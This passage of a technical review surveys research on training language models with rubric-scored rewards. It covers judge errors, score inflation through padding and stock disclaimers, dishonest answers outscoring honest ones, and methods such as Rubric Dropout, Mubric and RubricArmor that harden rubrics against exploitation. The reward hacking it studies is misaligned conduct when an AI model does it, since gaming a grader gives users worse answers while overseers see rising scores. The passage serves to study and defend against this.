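Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All three panel members reject the 3-point criterion, and they disagree about the 2-point one. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three members reject it. This requirement makes the rate a conservative estimate.

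| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The problem also occurred with larger models. When the team repeated the medical training with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

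The rate can rise without the judge making more mistakes, if it gives fewer correct new credits. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first, and the number of correct ones later falls from 61 to 21 while the number of wrong ones stays the same, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. A fall in correct credits probably contributed here, since the panel's scores levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising. This is equally bad for a developer, because most of what the judge newly rewards is still wrong.

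Training with the weak judge still improved the model. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 25% to a peak of 38%, then fell to 36%. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text gives the loss as a quarter, but its scores work out to 19%.) The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and barely declined.

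A judge that gives credit too easily can also stop distinguishing between answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge again gave answers credit for claiming to be correct. At one point in training, it gave full marks to all eight answers to a prompt in 41.2% of cases.

### Three recurring judge errors

The four training runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples in the table are invented and use the question about ibuprofen and warfarin.

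| Error | Share | Criterion | Sentence the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-met bundle | 36.0% | Warns about bleeding and names a safer painkiller | "Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely." |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | Tells the user not to take ibuprofen | "Many doctors are cautious about this combination." |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | "Ibuprofen can have side effects if you take warfarin." |

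The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but each kind of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges. These shares also hardly changed between subjects or during training. A better judge therefore makes fewer errors of every kind but doesn't eliminate any one kind.

Bundles may cause more than 36.0% of the errors. The second group includes another 16.6% of all errors, in which an answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. A criterion that asks for a recommendation and its reason is also a bundle, so some of these errors may belong in the first group. If all of them do, bundles account for just over half the errors.

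The judges made these errors despite instructions to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part, so a rubric writer should probably split multi-part criteria instead of relying on a stricter prompt. Stating the exact claim also leaves less room for a loose match, as it does with keyword criteria.

### The same answers with and without the rubric

To find faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to 500 prompts from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models judged the same answers both times, so the rubric is a more likely cause of the reversal than the judges.

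In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Quality fell less with the strong judge. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

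In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found a similar trade-off inside the rubric score. They divided rubrics into separate dimensions of quality, and scores on some dimensions fell as the total rose.

*Eat Your Precision* repeated the training on the same base model and medical prompts, and it gives examples of such answers. In one, a user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it. The trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started again under headings such as "Detailed Information" and "Detailed Medication Guidance". It recommended the same three antihistamines four times.

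A fluent answer can also contradict itself without losing points. In a physics problem, the trained model correctly calculated that moving a particle around a circle took 2π units of work. It then added a verification step that wrongly described the force as conservative. That would make the work zero, but the model kept its original answer. This answer would get full marks under a rubric that covered only the method and the final result.

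### More to include than to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the content of the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria 8.6%, and the rest 1.1%. The table shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training with the strong judge.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
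|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| *All presence-based criteria* | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
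| *All absence-based criteria* | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest gains were on disclaimers and mentions of a topic, which are easy to add. A model can attach "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any answer, but stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy requires specific medical knowledge.

One reason for the imbalance is that an answer's possible faults are harder to list than its required contents. The writer of the ibuprofen rubric can name the three or four things a good answer should say, but no list would cover every mistake a bad answer could make, such as calling the combination safe, recommending aspirin instead, giving the wrong dose of paracetamol or telling the user to stop taking warfarin.

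Some rubrics also require far more than the user wants. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces one from RubricHub for a question about the typical age of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. One sentence could answer the question. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another criterion calls for a brief answer without unnecessary detail, but many more criteria require extra content.

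Under such a rubric, a model can raise its score by writing more. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting another 1-point criterion and a 10% chance of being false. If no criterion covers that falsehood, the sentence adds 0.1 points on average. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" deters only the first mistake, because the answer loses those points once, however many mistakes it makes.

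The answers grew longer, from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting absence-based criteria had no such link with length or the number of claims. However, the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting presence-based criteria (−0.01). The trained model's answers therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, rather than because each claim was less reliable.

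### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues say these correlations do not prove that the imbalance caused the decline. They also had only enough computing power for one training run per setting. Later work helps with both problems.

#### Whether the result holds in other runs

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a different model, Qwen3-4B, three times on medical rubrics from the same collection. The model's average HealthBench score on criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on HealthBench's shared physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria cover, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

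When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in a long text. This evidence doesn't depend on a judge's overall preference, so it considerably strengthens the case in medicine.

Results differed in other subjects. The table shows how often the untrained model won when two judges compared answers without a rubric. It leaves out ties and cases where a judge chose a different answer when their order was reversed.

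| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model, while the other usually preferred the untrained one. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. So rubric training does not always make answers worse, and the result of a comparison without a rubric can depend heavily on the judge.

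#### Whether judging without a rubric is fair

The panel's prompt for judging without a rubric also set standards. It told the judges to give 5 out of 7 for factual correctness if an answer had one or two errors, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. An answer with 20 claims and two errors would get a 5, while one with 60 claims and six errors would get a 1, although 10% of the claims are false in both. Counting errors makes sense in medicine, where any error could hurt a patient, but it puts longer answers at a disadvantage. The prompt also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer.

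*Eat Your Precision* shows that results can depend heavily on the judge's prompt. One experimental version of its trained model won only 20.7% of comparisons with the untrained model under the panel's prompt, but 88.6% under a prompt from an earlier study. A model trained on ordinary rubrics won only 3.1% under the panel's prompt, and the paper does not report its result under the earlier one. A different prompt might therefore shrink the preference for the untrained model or even reverse it.

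The panel's preference is therefore evidence that the answers got worse by one reasonable standard, but it doesn't measure exactly how much worse. In medicine, the physician-written criteria also indicate a decline, and they are stronger evidence.

#### Whether the imbalance is the cause

If too little weight on faults is the cause, increasing that weight should help. *Eat Your Precision* tried this and two other changes on the medical prompts:

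| Training reward | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added, for necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with a check of every sentence | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The first two changes hardly helped. In the third, the judge checked whether each sentence was both necessary and correct, and the reward combined the share of sentences that passed with the usual rubric score. This change succeeded partly because the comparison used to test it also asked about conciseness and correctness. But the result is also consistent with the idea that a single criterion against errors does little to discourage further errors after the first, whereas here each additional failing sentence lowers the reward.

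*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to adding up points across criteria, which lets a model make up for missing the most important advice by meeting easier criteria. The researchers tested this before training the model by editing its answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

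They then trained models on the same criteria, word for word, but changed how the criteria produced a score. With ordinary addition, the score on the physician-written criteria had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. It fell only to 34.9 when related criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, and to 36.7 when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. Halving the maximum length left it at 27.1, so length alone was not the problem.

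Changing the scoring arithmetic therefore recovered roughly a third of the loss. Missing penalties could explain much of the rest, and the two explanations are compatible. A long list of easy presence-based criteria does more harm when each one earns points independently. The all-or-nothing groups also have a drawback, because they bundle criteria together and half-met bundles were the most common source of judge error.

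### A signal for when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap as a way for developers who can't afford a panel of frontier models to tell when training has stopped helping. The measure uses only the rubric and the model in training. It estimates how far the model's ordinary answers are from those it would write if it could see the criteria.

At each test, the developer puts the rubric in the model's prompt and has it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. The developer then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answers with the rubric and without it:

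gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

The calculation averages over the tokens in each answer, so long answers don't automatically have larger gaps. The gap is normally negative because the answers are more likely when the model can see the rubric. As the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops shrinking or widens again, the developer should consider stopping training.

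In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97), and the gap's best value came within 100 steps of the panel's best score. In the medical run with the weak judge, both occurred at step 250, but the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end and so gave no reason to stop earlier.

However, the measure can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because a closing gap means only that the model is learning to satisfy the rubric, whether or not the rubric is good. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even as the panel's ratings without the rubric fell.

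In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 75% of the points on medical questions when the model could see the rubric, but only 25% when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The untrained model could apparently already say most of what the rubrics rewarded, but left it out of ordinary answers. Much of what it learned in training may therefore have been what to add, rather than new medical knowledge.

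### Rubric Dropout

Stopping training early limits the damage, but the model also stops learning. *Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026 by another team at Scale AI and several universities, tries to make longer training safer by hiding some of the criteria. An easy trick for meeting one criterion then no longer earns points at every step.

The method changes only how the reward is calculated:

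1. At each training step, a program randomly removes a fixed share of the criteria for each prompt, but always keeps at least three.
2. The judge marks the 16 answers to that prompt against the full rubric.
3. The reward is the points earned on the remaining criteria divided by the points available for them. All 16 answers use the same subset, so their rewards are comparable.
4. The program chooses a new subset at the next step.

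The judge already marks every criterion in one call, so hiding some of them requires no extra calls. An answer that leads the others still leads on average, but its lead is less predictable when it depends on one heavily weighted criterion. An answer that leads only because of a stock disclaimer loses its lead whenever the program hides the disclaimer criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways usually keeps its lead.

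The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each model's answers to questions from outside its training set. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

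The table gives the stronger judge's average score from step 400 to step 600, after most of these declines had begun.

| Model and subject | No criteria hidden | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
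| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Hiding criteria helped in nearly every case, but it mostly slowed the decline instead of raising the best score. In medicine, the largest model's score peaked at 31.2% with no criteria hidden and 31.5% with half of them hidden. In science, the same model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were hidden. A developer who can identify the peak and stop training there would therefore gain little from hiding criteria.

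Hiding 60% of the criteria made the 8B medical model slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of the task. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also lowered the score, to 27.0%.

Overlapping criteria weaken the method because one copy can remain when the program hides another. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has a 50% chance of being hidden, the program hides all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit. In the reported comparisons, it raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

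The smaller gains may be due to chance, because the researchers ran almost every setting only once. The exception was the 4B medical model with half the criteria hidden. The first run, shown in the table, scored 26.2%, but the second scored 23.1%, slightly below the 23.2% without dropout. The reported 2.8-point gain from Block Dropout is relative to the second run. Both Block Dropout runs scored lower than the first run. The gains of five to seven points in science are more convincing, though they also need repeating.

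The stronger judge also used rubrics, so the study doesn't show whether people, or judges without a rubric, would prefer the answers. Hiding criteria can make a weak judge harder to exploit, but it can't add a penalty missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar point and repairs the rubric before training starts.

### Credit for text that is no longer there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies cases where the judge gives credit for something completely absent from the answer, which the paper calls vacuous credit. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

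To measure how often credit depends on the required content, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each answer, deleting everything that met the criterion from one and only general statements from the other. The judges then graded the copies, and the table shows how often the credit remained.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
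|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Most of the credit remained after GPT-5.5 deleted the text that was supposed to have earned it. The exact figures are accurate only if GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content, and some credit may have remained because it missed a sentence. Developers can easily run the same test before training. If a judge still marks "warns about bleeding" as met after someone deletes the warning, either the judge or the criterion needs attention.

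If a rubric gives equal credit to an answer that asks where the patient lives and one that only mentions regional guidelines, training on those scores won't teach the model to ask. If the second answer also earns a point for a disclaimer, training will favour the answer that doesn't ask.

Fan and Yoon make the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1:

- Satisfaction: whether the answer meets the requirement.
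- Coverage: whether it contains the required information or action.
- Support: whether the answer and the permitted evidence back this up.

The criterion then receives the lowest of the three scores. If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the criterion scores 0. A further limit lowers the reward if the answer as a whole makes unsupported claims, and another part of the formula penalises padding and irrelevance.

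The rubric also changes between stages of training. The method gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the model often fails, within limits that stop minor criteria from outweighing essential ones. It can clarify wording, for instance by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if judges agree more with a reference panel on separate answers and a review confirms that the requirement has not changed.

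The method raised accuracy for the study's three models on PubMedQA, a test with yes, no or maybe answers, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points over ordinary training on fixed rubrics. PubMedQA has an answer key, so a lenient judge can't explain these gains. But three other training algorithms also did much better than the ordinary one, and the method beat the best of them for each model by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each result comes from one training run.

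Removing the evidence checks lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.2 points, while keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered it by 3.2. A new model trained on the final rubric scored 9.0%, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for ordinary training. The final rubric had adapted to mistakes that the first model made late in training, and a new model starts with different ones.

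## Testing and repairing rubrics

Repairing a rubric during training fits it to one model's mistakes. Developers can instead look for faults before training by deliberately writing bad answers and checking whether they lose points. Two methods from autumn 2026 automate this. Mubric puts known defects into a good answer, while RubricArmor has a model write an answer that earns full marks but fails the task. In their own tests, both methods picked the better of two answers more often on average than rival methods.

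Changing a rubric is riskier than testing it. In one experiment, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% after a model reviewed a good rubric four times. A revised rubric therefore needs its own tests, on good answers as well as bad ones.

### Mubric: planting known defects

In mutation testing, software engineers check a set of tests by putting errors into a working program and seeing whether the tests catch them. *MUBRIC* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. If a rubric covers a requirement, an answer that breaks the requirement should score lower.

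They began by collecting defects. A language model compared 1,000 pairs of answers, listed what was wrong with the worse answer in each pair and grouped similar faults. This produced 201 reusable instructions for damaging an answer, such as leaving out required content, inventing a fact or breaking a chain of reasoning. For each new task, the method has six steps:

1. The judge model writes a rubric from the task alone, and another model writes a reference answer.
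2. A model chooses defects that suit the task and puts each one into a separate copy of the reference answer. A further check confirms that the defect is present and makes the answer worse.
3. The judge scores every copy from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The weighted scores give a total out of 100.
4. A defect counts as caught if the total falls by at least 8 points or the score on any one criterion falls by at least 2. The judge rescores apparent misses three times to rule out chance.
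5. For each missed defect, a model can reword a criterion, change its weight or add a new one.
6. The judge scores the same damaged copies with the new rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the rubric now penalises the defects more.

The table shows three examples from the paper. The undamaged answers scored 100 both before and after the revision.

| Task | Planted defect | Main change to the rubric | Damaged answer before | Damaged answer after |
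|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a recipe for tahini | Says toasting removes all the oil from sesame seeds | Adds a criterion against false claims about tahini | 100 | 87.5 |
| Estimate how many words people speak each day | Calculates 130 × 60 as 78,000 | Requires every intermediate calculation to be correct | 100 | 82.4 |
| Write code that shows a form's contents on a result page | Sends the user back to the empty form | Requires the contents to appear on the result page | 100 | 88.5 |

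In the second example, the original criterion already ruled out major calculation errors, but the judge still awarded full marks on it every time. The error was the judge's, and more explicit wording in the criterion corrected it. The new tahini criterion is deliberately general, so it can catch false claims that nobody planted, but only if the judge identifies them as false.

#### Results

The researchers tested Mubric on 703 tasks in science, programming, instruction-following and conversation, each with a better and a worse answer. The judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the better answer higher 57.27% of the time with Mubric's rubrics, compared with 49.78% for the best of six rival methods. Mubric led in eight of the ten combinations of judge and dataset.

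Guessing would be right half the time, so the scores below 50% probably mean that ties counted as wrong. A method that produces fewer ties would then have an advantage even if its criteria were no better. Comparing Mubric with simpler versions of itself is more informative. These results are for Gemini:

| Version | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| First rubric, with no revision | 47.94% |
| Revised once without any damaged answers | 45.38% |
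| Revised using defects invented for each task | 44.24% |
| Full method | 51.78% |

Revising the rubric without evidence made it worse, even though the reviser was the same model that Mubric uses. Revising it based on defects taken from real answers improved it by 3.84 points.

Mubric's last step is a weak test because it reuses the damaged answers that prompted the revision and compares them with only one good answer. If the new criterion demanded a detail that happened to be in the reference answer, the revision could pass and still penalise other good answers.

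### RubricArmor: searching for a bad answer with full marks

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the rubric and asks it to find a flawed answer that would still score well, rather than starting from a list of defects. The paper is by a separate team, whose first two authors are also named Yang and Zhang. In its simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts the city in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

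Each round of the method involves four roles as well as the judge:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. If the judge gives the answer full marks, a quality checker decides whether the defect is real and serious. The checker can't see the criteria or the score.
3. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
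4. If the judge now fails the answer on at least one criterion, a reviewer checks that the change addresses the defect, keeps the other valid requirements and doesn't exclude good answers.

The cycle stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. The attacker and repairer can see earlier attempts and repairs, which should make them less likely to undo a previous fix.

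The reviewer is necessary because a lower score for the bad answer doesn't prove that the repair is good. The table shows three invented repairs for the Paris example, each adding one criterion to "Names Paris as the capital".

| Added criterion | "Paris" | "Paris, in Asia" | "Paris, in Africa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Says that Paris is in Europe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Does not put Paris in Asia | 2/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |
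| Does not give a wrong location for Paris | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three repairs lower the score of the answer that prompted them. The first also penalises a correct answer to a question that doesn't require a location, and the second detects only one wrong continent. Only the third distinguishes the good answer from both bad ones.

#### Results

The RubricArmor team tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, with half credit for ties:

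| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the task | 70.11% |
| Best rival method (*Chasing the Tail*) | 73.97% |
| Attacker describes defects but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes an answer without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The two partial versions show that the method needs both a complete answer and a deliberate defect. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy on one set of difficult conversations fell from 74.67% to 69.08%. The researchers suspect that repairs based on unconfirmed defects penalised good answers.

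RubricArmor did not score highest on every test set. On JudgeBench's reasoning questions, it scored 67.11%, below two alternatives, which scored 68.12% and 67.79%. On the difficult conversations, a model trained to write rubrics scored 79.06% and RubricArmor scored 78.73%. The gain also depended on the model that wrote the rubric. RubricArmor raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on JudgeBench from 62.10% to 73.63%, but GLM-5.1's only from 85.40% to 86.29%.

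The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user requests. They evaluated each model on five measures, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. *Chasing the Tail* narrowly won the other two, but did worse than RubricArmor on the versions of those measures that corrected for length or style. This suggests that RubricArmor's models did not win simply by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers.

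The trained models also improved on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. The largest gain was from 28.9% to 32.2%, compared with 29.6% after training on directly written rubrics. This is encouraging because medical rubric training had lowered another model's score on physician-written criteria. But that model trained on medical questions with different rubrics, so the two results are not directly comparable.

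None of these tests measures how often a new attacker could still exploit the finished rubrics. Hiding the score from the quality checker prevents one kind of bias, but the checker may still make the same mistakes as the attacker because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played all four roles in the main experiment.

### Deciding whether an answer is bad

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *ImpossibleRubrics* how much such tests depend on the model that confirms the defects. They wrote 169 tasks that require a conclusion the evidence can't support. One requires the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence supplied contains no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be calculated scored 36.

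The researchers had an attacker try to exploit rubrics written by eleven models on 150 of these tasks. Depending on the model that wrote the rubric, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of tasks. They then took 45 pairs of rubrics and attacks and changed only the model that decided whether the attacking answer was dishonest. The share of attacks counted as successful was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer therefore can't compare two rubrics' results unless the same model checked the attacks on both.

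On 45 especially difficult tasks, a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the share of successful attacks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5's rubrics and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5's. No attack succeeded against reference rubrics that followed a written statement of what the evidence allowed.

The benchmark also includes 48 answerable tasks, some of which look impossible. These tasks guard against repairing a rubric by making it reward every refusal. Such a rubric would resist all the attacks on impossible tasks, but it would also reward models for refusing to answer reasonable questions.

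### PReMISE: auditing the rubric and judge together

The same judge can behave very differently with two rubrics, so *PReMISE*, which researchers at Amazon published in May 2026, audits each combination of judge and rubric. It is for general rubrics that apply to many different requests. The audit has four parts, which the paper calls axes:

- Structural adequacy: three models check whether each criterion tests one thing, is consistent, concrete and clear in scope, and can be decided from the evidence.
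- Reliability: different judges should agree, and one judge should give similar results on repeated runs and with reworded criteria.
- Preference fit: the criteria should suit the requests and help the judge predict which answer people preferred.
- Adversarial robustness: an attacker writes 500 answers per criterion that should score well while violating its purpose. The fool rate is the share that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as exploits.

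The researchers audited rubrics from six methods, and none was best on all four axes. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to robustness. The rubrics that were easiest to fool (52%) had fairly high agreement (0.56, where 1 is perfect), while the hardest to fool (30%) had the lowest (0.32).

But a low fool rate can also be misleading, because a rubric that hardly tests anything can be difficult to exploit. In the dataset where the researchers measured this, the criteria in the hardest-to-fool rubric applied to only 3% of requests, which gave the attacker few chances.

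#### Two repairs

One way to repair a rubric is to remove criteria on which the answers people prefer do not usually score higher. For example, a criterion about length may separate two answers without showing which is better. After this repair, average accuracy in predicting human preferences rose from 65.0% to 68.6% across three judges and two ways of prompting them.

Much of this gain only undid harm from the original rubric. When the judges gave a verdict directly, the original rubric was worse than no rubric with all three judges. The repaired rubric beat no rubric by 0.8 points with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.2 points with Kimi K2.5, but was 0.6 points worse with Qwen3-32B.

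The other repair changes the wording to make criteria harder to exploit. A model can choose from seven kinds of edit:

| Problem | Example of an edit |
|---|---|
| The criterion is irrelevant to some requests | Apply a code criterion only if the user asked for code |
| It rewards surface features | Give no credit for headings that add no meaning |
| A serious mistake costs too little | Limit the score to 2 out of 5 if any claim is false |
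| It bundles several qualities | Score helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately |
| It is vague | Replace "good reasoning" with stated assumptions, intermediate steps and a conclusion that follows |
| A known trick earns credit | State that listing paper titles does not show expertise |
| Other strengths hide a core failure | Limit the total unless the answer is correct |

The method tests each edit on answers not used to write it. It accepts the new wording only if the fool rate falls and reliability drops by no more than a set limit. Under a strict limit, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. With no limit on reliability, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488. A developer must therefore decide how much agreement to give up for a rubric that is harder to exploit.

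The exact fool rates are uncertain. Three people checked 42 answers and found 19 real exploits. The model used to confirm exploits caught 16 of them but also flagged six legitimate answers. A rubric edit could therefore lower the measured fool rate partly by penalising unusual but good answers.

### When revisions make a rubric worse

A good average score on a benchmark is not enough evidence to accept a revised rubric for use in another domain. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) found that natural-looking edits could lower a judge's accuracy in a target domain by up to 27.9% while maintaining its performance on standard benchmarks. The edits kept the original criteria, so a reader who compared the two versions might not have noticed a problem. Other models trained on the judge's preferences acquired the same bias.

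*Rubrics Carry the Standard* shows that a model's revisions can quickly damage a rubric. In its main experiment, an AI agent inspected simulated cloud systems and reported security weaknesses. A report had to meet every criterion to pass. Over four rounds, the researchers asked Claude models to review the rubrics for gaps and ambiguity.

Claude Opus 5.5 added requirements the task did not contain, especially advice on how to fix each weakness. In one run, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered the share less, to 63.9%.

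Another rubric became too lenient. It had an open criterion that required the report to mention every other real weakness, and this caught all the omissions that the rubric's writer had not anticipated. Opus deleted the criterion as vague, while Sonnet replaced it with a fixed list. After four rounds, the rubrics caught only 8% to 25% of those omissions. Removing vague wording is usually a good idea, but a broad criterion may be the only one that covers unforeseen faults.

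The all-or-nothing scoring made unnecessary criteria unusually costly. If k criteria make independent mistakes and criterion i passes a share pᵢ of correct answers, then:

share of correct answers that pass = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If an answer must meet all ten criteria in a rubric, and each criterion independently fails 5% of correct answers by mistake, only about 60% of correct answers will pass. In a rubric that adds up points, a bad criterion affects only the points assigned to it, but it still rewards the wrong behaviour in training.

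One model-written rubric contained unnecessary requirements and passed only 5.6% of correct reports. Tests written by the same model did not reveal the problem. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of 72 test reports, but only because the tests contained the same unnecessary requirements. After one revision based on 36 reports with correct pass-or-fail labels, the rubric passed more than 80% of correct reports.

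### Deciding whether to accept a revision

The same researchers compared ways to decide which revisions to accept. One method measures what each criterion contributes. If several criteria fail the same report, each gets an equal share of the responsibility:

share of each failed criterion = 1 ÷ number of criteria that failed the report

This share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. If a flawed report fails only criterion A, deleting A would let it pass. If it fails both A and B, each gets half the credit, and the report would still fail if the developer deleted one of them. Of 186 criteria that the models had deleted, 78 were each the only criterion to catch some flawed report, and only two had wrongly failed a correct one.

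| Rule for accepting revisions | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Results on labelled reports must not get noticeably worse | Accepted a change that cut correct passes on other reports from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Protect criteria that came from people or labels, and block new ones that fail most reports | Let in harmful criteria that failed fewer than half the reports |
| Protect criteria that alone catch a flaw, and block new ones that fail correct reports | Allowed models to delete criteria for rare flaws |
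| Combine the second and third rules | Failed in one of ten sequences of revisions |

The combined rule kept nine of the ten sequences within five points of their starting quality. It was less effective on a set of summaries that people had labelled, where two rounds of revision lowered the share of good summaries that passed from 78.4% to 58.8% without the rule and to 68.6% with it. Claude models wrote, revised and applied all the rubrics, so judges from other companies might disagree more.

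These results suggest a safer procedure:

1. Before changing anything, collect answers from the kind of work the rubric will score and have people label them. Keep some of them hidden from whoever writes the revision.
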